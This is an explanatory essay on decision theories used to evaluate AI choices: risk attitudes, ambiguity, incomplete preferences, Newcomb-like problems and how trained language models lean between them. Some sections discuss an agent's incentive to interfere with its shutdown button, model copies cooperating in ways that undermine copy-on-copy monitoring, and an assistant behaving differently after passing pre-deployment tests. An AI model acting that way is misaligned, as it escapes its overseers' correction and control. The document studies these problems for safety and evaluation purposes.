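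Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), adds a function *r* for how much weight the chooser gives to a chance of doing better. Order the outcomes from worst, *x*₁, to best, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. Then:

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + Σ *r*(*P*ᵢ) × [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)], summing from *i* = 2 to *n*.

The chooser starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the improvement's probability. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that *r*(*p*) = *p* gives ordinary expected utility, while *r*(*p*) = √*p* makes the chooser risk-seeking. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p*² makes the chooser risk-averse, because a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

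Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1 and winning $5 million has a utility of 2. L2 offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so with *r*(*p*) = *p*² its REU is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Lottery | Expected utility | REU with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| L2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
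| L4 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Expected utility picks L2 and L4, while REU picks L1 and L4, as most people do.

Gustafsson also has a money pump for this pattern, and it doesn't assume completeness. An agent holds a ticket for a coin flip that gives L3 on heads and L2 on tails. It would pay $10 to swap L3 for L4 after heads, or L2 for L1 after tails. But a coin flip between L4 and L1 gives the same chance of each prize as the original ticket: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The agent can foresee that it will pay $10 without improving its chances, so it would pay $5 now to stop the later offers. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every trade.

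An agent could avoid the loss by sticking to its original plan after the coin lands, but it would then act against its own preferences. So the drawback of Buchak's rule depends on whether the agent makes a single choice or a series of linked ones. The money pump has no practical effect on a single choice, and someone who likes the certainty of L1 may accept the theoretical drawback. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that popular choices may not count against a normative theory at all.

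The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg question whether REU still yields the Allais choices once the outcomes include the uncertainty in the rest of a person's life. Buchak (2017) defends the theory against them in *Replies to Commentators*. The objection matters to an evaluator because it means REU's ranking of the options can depend on how much of the future the decision problem includes.

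### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's lotteries have known probabilities, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which the probabilities are partly unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, since they know the chance of red is one in three. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", since they know the chance of winning is two in three. Under SEU, the first preference implies that they consider red more probable than black. The second implies that they consider black more probable than red, because yellow wins in both bets. Holding both preferences therefore violates the sure-thing principle.

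REU doesn't permit these choices either. It changes the weight of a probability but still uses one probability for each colour, so red and black can't each be more likely than the other. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility. The chooser has a set *C* of probability assignments instead of one. The value of an act *a* is its lowest expected utility across the set:

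*V*(*a*) = the minimum, over every *p* in *C*, of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*).

The chooser then picks the act with the highest value. Suppose the set includes every mix from 0 to 60 black balls, and winning has a utility of 1.

| Bet | Least favourable mix | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Any | 1/3 |
| Black | No black balls | 0 |
| Red or yellow | No yellow balls | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | Any | 2/3 |

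Maxmin therefore picks red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". It doesn't permit the Allais choices, because when the probabilities are known, the set contains only one assignment and the rule reduces to expected utility.

Maxmin changes some decisions at the hospital. Suppose the evidence puts a patient's chance of illness somewhere between 2% and 7%. At the midpoint of 4.5%, discharge has an expected loss of 0.45 and referral 0.50, so maximising expected utility means discharging the patient. At 7%, the expected loss from discharge rises to 0.70 while referral stays at 0.50, so maxmin means referring the patient. If the true rate among such patients is 3%, discharge has the lower expected loss, and by referring them the hospital accepts a higher one to guard against a rate that may never occur.

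A very wide set of probability assignments makes maxmin avoid any action that could go badly under some remote hypothesis, and a narrow one gives little protection. Maxmin also ignores how plausible each assignment in the set is. Gustafsson argues that his money pump for the Allais pattern also works against Ellsberg's pattern.

AI systems can face the Ellsberg problem too. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, suggests that they largely avoid it because designers are choosing agents that aren't human to begin with. But language models widely violate the standard axioms, according to research that Andrews cites, and thin evidence is a problem for any chooser. A system that knows nothing about the mix of balls can report a one-in-three chance of black, but it would report the same chance if it knew the urn held exactly 30 black balls.

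### Options a chooser can't rank

The insurance manager who couldn't decide about claims with a 15% to 25% chance of being complex may have incomplete preferences. She neither prefers one action nor finds the two equally good, which Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. If she were indifferent about a claim at 20%, making referral slightly cheaper would lead her to prefer it, but with a preferential gap she still wouldn't be able to choose.

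A gap also differs from not having compared two options yet. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, and he likens this to a calculator's ability to add two numbers without having stored their sum. A model that has never compared two job offers has a gap between them only if it would fail to rank them when asked.

An agent with a gap in its preferences is harder to exploit than one with a cycle. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and also between B and A minus a dollar. It might swap A for B and then B for A minus a dollar, losing a dollar. But its preferences don't require either trade, so the exploiter may only get it to swap A for B.

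Gustafsson therefore adds a precaution principle. An agent shouldn't take a path that might lead to something worse than a sure alternative and can't lead to anything better. His Precaution Money Pump makes four offers to an agent that holds A, and dealing again ends when the agent accepts:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B minus $1.

The agent has a gap between A and B, meaning that it prefers neither, and these small fees don't change that. At the fourth offer it might keep A or take B minus $1. It therefore accepts B at the third, since refusing could leave it with B minus $1 and can't leave it with anything it prefers to B. At the second offer it faces a gap between A minus $2 and B, so it might choose either. Accepting the first offer gives it A minus $1. Refusing could lead to A minus $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to A minus $1,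 so it accepts and pays $1 for A, which it could have kept for free.

The argument fails if the agent remembers what it has turned down. An agent that has refused B could adopt a rule against taking B minus $1 later. It would then keep A at the fourth offer and have no reason to pay at the start. Gustafsson considers a similar rule, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and he accepts that this would block the money pump. But he objects that once B is no longer available, taking B minus $1 does not seem irrational.

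To keep her resolution, the job candidate had to choose A even though she preferred C at that moment. The agent with incomplete preferences only has to choose A from a pair it can't rank, so following its plan never goes against its preferences. Such an agent can avoid exploitation if it has memory and a suitable rule for using it.

### Shutdown

Incomplete preferences may even be useful. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* notes that some proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown rely on giving up completeness. The philosopher Elliott Thornley developed one such proposal in 2024. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Making the agent exactly indifferent to shutdown is fragile, because a small extra reward for staying on would make it prefer to stay on.

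Thornley's agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Suppose it can leave its shutdown button alone or spend one unit of resources to interfere with it:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Value if shut down early | Value if it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 | 10 |
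| Interfere | 10% | 4 | 9 |

An agent that maximises expected value interferes with the button, because that gives 8.5 and leaving it alone gives 7.5. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone is better whether shutdown comes early (5 against 4) or not (10 against 9). The change in the chance of shutdown doesn't count in favour of interfering, since the agent has no preference between a short run and a long one.

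A gap alone wouldn't produce this behaviour, because an agent that can't rank two options might still choose either. The proposal also needs a rule that the agent rejects any action that is worse than an alternative for every shutdown time. This rule deters interference only if interference uses resources, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to avoid it. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown always takes some resources, which is plausible, though the amount could be tiny and a system might not notice it.

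Another objection is that the gaps may not last. In 2023 John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with gaps can often do better by committing in advance to how it will settle them, so a capable agent would tend to fill them in. A rule that relies on memory reduces the pressure from money pumps, but a system that can change its own policies may still fill in its gaps.

Training is also difficult. Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in simulated grids to choose randomly between short and long runs while still doing well within each length. This doesn't show that the agents find the two lengths incomparable, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. A better test would add a small reward to one length and check that the agent still varies its choice. Even a successfully trained agent could do harm before anyone shut it down, or leave other programs running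 afterwards.

### Taking risks for someone else

A system that acts for a principal has to adopt some attitude to risk, and it isn't obvious whose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the problem with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, and both could certainly get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one.

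If the good dinner has a utility of 10, the mediocre one 4 and no dinner 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so an assistant that maximises expected utility would gamble for both of them. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble has an REU of 2.5, so an assistant that used this function for Kate would book the mediocre restaurant. One could instead adjust Kate's utilities to reflect that she values reliability more. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this approach but don't favour it.

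Attitudes to risk matter more as stakes grow. The same paper describes a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1, and another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but few people would want an assistant to treat them alike. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the REU is 1.75 for the small bet and about −500,000 for the large one.

The paper describes two kinds of system. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk, much as a personal assistant follows an employer's wishes. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or tightly limits, much as professional standards limit what lawyers do for clients. Most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations, so a risk-neutral proxy would often displease its user. But a proxy for a reckless user could harm other people, and the developer may share responsibility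 for that harm.

To copy a user's attitude, the developer also has to find out what it is. The authors report that choices in hypothetical gambles don't predict actual choices well and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. A single "cautious" setting also can't represent all the kinds of risk aversion they distinguish. One person may dislike unknown probabilities, another may ignore very unlikely outcomes, and a third may care most about the worst case.

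When a system acts for many people, its designer has to decide whether it stands in for each individual or for those responsible for the whole population. Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem. Suppose 10,000 diners all share Kate's attitude. Systems acting as proxies for each diner would all book the mediocre restaurant, for a total utility of 40,000. If they all gambled instead and the results were independent, the total would almost certainly be between 48,000 and 52,000. A developer or regulator looking at the whole population may therefore want the systems to be close to risk-neutral, even though every user would want caution.

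The larger total isn't a decisive reason to gamble. About 5,000 people would go without dinner, and the gains would go to other people. The results also might not be independent. If the systems shared a faulty estimate and the real chance of a table was 30%, the total would be about 30,000, less than the total from booking the mediocre restaurant for everyone.

The argument for risk neutrality is stronger for an insurer, which keeps the total gain or loss from thousands of claims, than for a claimant, who usually has only one claim at stake.

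### Which rule to use

The choice of rule depends mainly on how good the probabilities are and who bears the results.

| Kind of decision | Suitable rule | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases, good records, and one principal who bears the total | Subjective expected utility | One wrong probability can affect every case, and a good total can hide serious losses to individuals |
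| A single important choice with known odds, for a principal who wants protection from bad outcomes | REU, with the principal's own *r* | *r* is hard to measure, and linked choices can lead to a sure loss |
| Thin or conflicting evidence and a severe worst case | Maxmin expected utility | The result depends on the set of probabilities, and the caution can be expensive |
| Goods that the principal can't rank | Reject options that are clearly worse, then let the principal choose | Several options may remain, and the system has to remember what it has refused |

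Expected utility can give implausible answers when prizes have no upper limit. Naudé gives the classic example of a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. A utility function with an upper limit avoids the problem. Ignoring very small probabilities also avoids it, but a system that ignores a one-in-a-million risk of disaster on each of ten million occasions should expect about ten disasters.

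Naudé also argues that expected utility restricts AI systems to "small worlds", narrow applications where the theory's demands are realistic. Triage with three actions and two states is close to a small world, but an assistant with access to a person's email, money and calendar works in a much broader setting. An evaluator should therefore be less confident in any single verdict on the assistant's choices.

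A cautious rule can also double-count a worry that the costs already include. With the original costs, REU with *r*(*p*) = *p*² lowers the hospital's threshold for discharge from 5% to about 2.5%. If the hospital had already raised the cost of a missed illness to 10 because it dreads such cases, using REU as well would make the system more cautious than the hospital wants. The evaluator should check what the costs include before adding a separate attitude to risk.

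Often the choice of rule makes no difference. If a patient's chance of illness is between 10% and 20%, referral is best under maxmin, and also under expected utility and REU at the midpoint of 15%. A system that discharges this patient has made a mistake by all three standards. If the chance is between 2% and 7%, discharge is best under expected utility at the midpoint, but referral is best under the other two rules. The evaluator then has to agree on a rule with the hospital before calling either action an error.

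## Evaluating choices that others can predict or copy

To compute an expected utility, an evaluator needs a probability for each state of the world. In the triage example, sending a patient home doesn't affect whether the patient is ill, and it gives the system no new evidence about the illness. But a language model may deal with people who have studied how it behaves, or with other copies of itself. Its choice can then be evidence about what those people predicted or what the copies chose, even if it doesn't affect either. Decision theorists disagree about whether the probabilities should take that evidence into account.

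### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only the opaque box, or take both. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all of this except the guess. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

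| Action | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's argument that two ways of reasoning about the problem both seem valid. One is to treat the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the agent takes one box, there is a 90% chance that the predictor expected this, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000. If the agent takes both, there is only a 10% chance that the opaque box is full, so the expected payoff is 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000.

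The other way starts from the fact that the opaque box is already full or empty. Let *q* be the agent's probability that it is full. Taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of *q* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the value of *q*, so it is the better choice.

Both calculations follow the expected-utility formula. The evidential calculation uses a 90% probability of a full box for one action and 10% for the other, while the causal calculation uses the same probability for both. So "maximise expected utility" isn't a complete standard until the evaluator says which probabilities to use.

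Redrawing the table doesn't settle whether to take one box or two. If the states are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", they have probabilities of 90% and 10% for either action, and taking one box has the higher expected payoff. But once the predictor has made its guess, the agent's choice determines whether the guess was right. Someone who favours the causal calculation would therefore say that these states are partly effects of the action.

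The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because with these prizes the evidential calculation favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

### Three theories and the arguments over them

Philosophers have turned the two calculations into general theories, which they still debate in papers such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

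- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. It recommends one box.
- *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the action would bring about. It recommends both boxes.
- *Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the newest. As Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define it, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output of that function would have the best results. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the same function, so the output "take one box" leads to a full box. FDT recommends one box.

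The main argument for CDT is that the agent can't change what is in the box. A friend who could see inside it would want the agent to take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. The usual reply is that agents who take one box end up richer. About 90 out of 100 of them get the million, compared with about 10 out of 100 who take both. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that an agent who finds the box empty could not have won the million by choosing differently.

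That answer is less convincing when a causal agent loses its own money. In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box is always full, so the buyer must think that one of them has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 by the causal calculation, so the buyer pays $1 for it. But a box that the buyer takes is full only 25% of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average. The buyer therefore loses an average of 25 cents per purchase, when it could have bought nothing. It could instead choose a box with a coin flip that the seller can't predict, which would give an average profit of at least 50 cents, but this wouldn't work for an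 AI system whose random numbers are predictable.

The case for EDT is that it uses everything the agent knows, including what its own choice reveals. Critics reply that it can recommend an action just because the action would be good news. Suppose a perfect predictor sends a company a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal at the company and it will pay, or there is a scandal that will cost it $150 million and it will refuse. If the company gets the letter and pays, it can be sure that there is no scandal. EDT therefore recommends paying $100 million over losing $150 million, although the payment doesn't prevent a scandal.

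Critics also use the Smoking Lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. EDT's defenders reply that an agent who notices the desire already has that evidence, and smoking adds no more. This reply works only if the agent can observe the desire that drives its choice.

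Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT on the grounds that it earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the Smoking Lesion, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that last problem, a driver finds a stranded traveller in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $100 once they arrive. Once in town, he knows he is safe, so paying would neither cause his rescue nor be evidence of it. A traveller who follows CDT or EDT would therefore keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert, but she would rescue a traveller who follows FDT.

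| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Blackmail letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Smoking Lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke, though its defenders dispute this | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

Nobody has a general method for applying FDT. If a function returns "pay", supposing that it returns "refuse" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and it is unclear what else would be true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, called such suppositions logical counterfactuals and listed them as a topic for future research. It is also unclear how similar two systems must be to count as computing the same function.

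### Copies of a model, and models under test

Copies of a language model are common, while predictors who hand out millions exist only in thought experiments. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes two copies in a prisoner's dilemma. They have the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same prompt, and each chooses without seeing the other's answer. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

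Defecting earns a copy 1 extra point whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. EDT's recommendation depends on how likely the copies are to choose alike. If that probability is *r*, the expected payoff is *r* − (1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1 for cooperating and 2(1 − *r*) for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating when *r* is above 75%.

An evaluator should first check who the points belong to. If both copies work for the same company, the company cares about the total, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Each copy then adds a point by cooperating, whatever the other does, so CDT also recommends cooperating. The theories' recommendations differ only when the copies serve different principals. Even then, cooperation may be bad for everyone else. In one prompt from the Kimi experiment, the copies represent two vendors, and cooperating means holding prices instead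 of slashing them, which keeps prices high for customers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models raises a related safety problem. Models that lean towards EDT may be better at cooperating with each other without communicating. This could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another, though it could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

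Testing before deployment creates a problem like Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose a developer will release an assistant only if tests indicate that it always asks before spending money, and the tests are right 90% of the time. Once released, the assistant does work worth 100 to its user, and on one occasion it could save 5 by not asking. An assistant that always asks has a 90% chance of passing, so its expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. One that would skip the question has a 10% chance of passing, so its expected value is 0.1 × 105 = 10.5. But an assistant in use has already passed, so both CDT and EDT favour skipping the question and saving the 5. An evaluator who scored only that choice would count asking as a mistake, even though assistants that always ask have the higher expected value before testing.

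### Judging an act and judging a policy

Evaluators can avoid this result by scoring the assistant's policy, its complete rule for what to do in each situation, including any randomness. They compare policies and let other people's predictions change with the policy, whereas evaluators who score a single act compare the actions available now and hold fixed everything that has already happened, including those predictions.

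The two methods can disagree about the blackmail letter. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a scandal. A company whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 150 = $100.5 million. A company whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 150 = $1.5 million. Refusing is a far better policy, even though EDT recommends paying once the letter has arrived.

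Policies also matter when a model samples its answers at random. Suppose each copy in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability *c*. Given *c*, the copies' answers are independent, so defecting yields an average of 2*c* points and cooperating yields 2*c* − 1. But a copy's average payoff under the whole policy is *c*, so the best policy is to always cooperate. At *c* = 60%, each act of cooperation appears to lose 1 point, but increasing *c* to 100% would raise the average payoff from 0.6 to 1.

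Ordinary deployments can have the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and this experiment might favour careful driving. If the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

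The insurance desk could have this problem too. Suppose it costs $200 to pay a small, doubtful claim and $500 to contest one, so paying is cheaper for any single claim. If people know the system always pays, they might file 1,000 such claims a year, at a cost of $200,000. If they know it contests them, they might file 100, at a cost of $50,000. The number of claims depends on the policy, so past claims are a poor guide to what a new policy would cost.

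Developers have a strong reason to judge policies, even if they accept CDT. A developer chooses a model before other people observe it and predict what it will do. That choice causes the predictions, so under CDT the developer should build a system that takes one box. The answer differs only if the predictor made the prediction before the developer chose, for example by studying an older version of the model.

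One weakness of policy evaluation is that the evaluator has to estimate how people will respond to a rule they haven't seen yet. The 1,000 and 100 claims in the insurance example are guesses, and the conclusion reverses if contesting claims only reduces the number to 500. The insurer's total also leaves out the harm to honest people whose claims it contests.

### What language models choose

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents do. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. The 407 capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given situation, have correct answers. A second expert checked each of those answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130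 questions are about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box. They don't count towards the score because they have no agreed answers.

This split matters because a model can understand CDT perfectly and still reject it. In the original study, models that scored higher on capability tended to favour EDT's answers over CDT's. In 2026, Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models. Both capability and agreement with EDT rose when a model used more computation to answer. The capability questions are now nearly too easy to separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly.

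Capable models that choose EDT's answers may be following FDT instead. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about an earlier Claude model, people who worked on the dataset explain that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of its questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. In the Kimi experiment, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 of its samples.

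Twelve transcripts is a small sample, and Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions. Mythos 5 may also have been repeating what it had read. In a transcript about the blackmail letter, it named the paper the problem came from, recalled the paper's conclusion, and worked out which answer was expected.

Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn its user after noticing that her program will train an agent to behave more like CDT than EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 said no in all four runs, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model could say no because it thinks the matter is too minor to mention.

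In informal tests, models take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported this in 2025, and *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found the same with models from early 2026. The 2025 post also mentions pilot results in which models seemed less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves. If further tests confirm this, a model's answer to Newcomb's problem is a poor guide to how it would treat its copies.

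### What training rewards

Training can favour one decision theory even if nobody intends it to. Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their learners estimate the average reward from each action and come to choose the action with the highest estimate. In their small version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box gives a reward of 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both gives 15 or 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee its random choices, so it fills the box with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking one box.

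| Learner's chance of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box, which yields an average of 10. But in every row, taking both yields 5 more than taking one. A learner that starts at 50% learns from this difference to take both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, so both averages fall, but the gap between them stays the same. If the learner settles on a policy, it is to always take both, which yields an average of 5.

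Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given that the learner is following that policy. A learner that keeps trying every action, and whose estimates become accurate, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this example, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy.

The learner may also never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one he predicts the traveller will choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between the cities. In simulations of a similar problem, learners whose choices shifted more gradually as their estimates changed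 often did settle, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

The theorem has limits. A learner that stops exploring might never discover that taking both boxes pays more, and could keep taking one. The result also depends on the predictor reading the policy. If the predictor instead foresees each choice with 90% accuracy, a learner that tries both actions will average about $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both, and learn to take one. Learners that estimate the value of whole policies can also avoid the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to develop methods that evaluate policies more directly.

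Developers often train language models with methods that directly adjust the probabilities of a model's answers. Bell and colleagues didn't study these methods. The Kimi experiment tested one of them on Kimi K2.6, a language model made by Moonshot AI. For each prisoner's dilemma prompt, the model gave 16 answers, and each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely. If 8 answers cooperate and 8 defect, each cooperating answer gets a grade of (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07 and each defecting answer gets 16/15 = 1.07. Training therefore rewards defection, even though the group's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0 once every answer defects.

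The effect spread to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The experimenters designed the setting to make the effect easy to produce, and they say it may be much weaker in ordinary training. The result still shows that a model's stated decision theory can be a side effect of how its developer graded it.

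### Scoring a system while the dispute is open

An evaluator can often avoid the dispute by checking whether the action is evidence about the state beyond what the system already knows. For a triage system with fixed records, it usually isn't, and all three theories give the same verdict. If the action is evidence, the evaluator should specify in the decision problem who makes the prediction, when they make it, whether they predict the act or the policy, and how accurate they are.

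Where the theories still disagree, the evaluator should report a verdict for each and avoid calling a choice a mistake if it is wrong under only one of them. An overall score may hide which theory was used. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, points out that when an agent tries to please an overseer who scores its actions by expected utility, there are two decision theories involved, the agent's and the overseer's. Suppose the overseer gives one-boxing a score of 900,000 and two-boxing a score of 101,000. Even an agent that follows CDT would take one box, because its choice causes its score. The test would therefore reveal the overseer's theory but little about the agent's.

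Some errors don't depend on which of these theories is right. If the transparent box holds $900,000 instead of $1,000 and the predictor is 90% accurate, taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $1,000,000 by the evidential calculation. The causal calculation and FDT also favour taking both. A model that still takes one box has probably recognised the famous problem and repeated its usual answer. Versions with changed payoffs and accuracy are therefore a better test of reasoning than the original.

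The evaluator can also check whether a system applies one theory throughout. EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box from a 90% accurate predictor and cooperating with a copy that has a 90% chance of making the same choice, while CDT recommends neither. A system that takes one box but defects against the copy is inconsistent unless something explains the difference, such as a belief that the copy is less similar to it than the prompt claims. The evaluator can check for that belief by asking the system how likely the copy is to make the same choice.

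When a developer is deciding whether to deploy a system, the evaluator should judge the policy, since that is what the developer is choosing. The test needs to give other people time to learn the policy and respond to it. A car company could run only careful cars in some cities and only aggressive ones in others, for long enough that local drivers adapt. Alternating the two styles daily in one city would miss their response.

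## Testing an AI system's probabilities

The triage system that estimated an 8% chance of illness as 3% followed the expected-utility rule but still sent home a patient it should have referred. An evaluator therefore needs to test the system's probabilities separately. The evaluator can check them for coherence before anyone uses the system, but has to wait for real outcomes to check their accuracy.

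### Bets that win whatever happens

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a price. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, it should accept 60 cents as the price for either buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. A bettor can sell it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for $0.50. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 on exactly one ticket, making 10 cents whether or not it rains. The bettor staked two units, one on each ticket, so the profit is 0.05 per unit. A set of bets that loses the model money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

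In a theorem published in 1937, de Finetti showed that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if no single probability distribution over the possible states could produce all of them.

Andrews uses the theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. The evaluator asks for the probability *p*ᵢ of each of several events and lists every state that could occur. The bettor puts a stake *b*ᵢ on each event, positive for a bet that it happens and negative for a bet that it doesn't. The largest guaranteed profit is then:

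*L* is the maximum, over all stakes *b*ᵢ whose sizes add up to at most 1, of the minimum, over all states *s*, of Σ *b*ᵢ × (1ᵢ(*s*) − *p*ᵢ).

Here 1ᵢ(*s*) is 1 if event *i* happens in state *s* and 0 if it doesn't. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. In the rain example, the best stake is −0.5 on each event. If it rains, the bettor loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on the first bet and wins 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the second. If it stays dry, the bettor wins 0.30 on the first and loses 0.25 on the second. The profit is 0.05 either way, and no other stakes guarantee more.

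By a standard result about linear programs, *L* is also the smallest amount by which the evaluator must be allowed to move each probability to make them all coherent. For example, moving 0.6 and 0.5 down by 0.05 each gives 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1.

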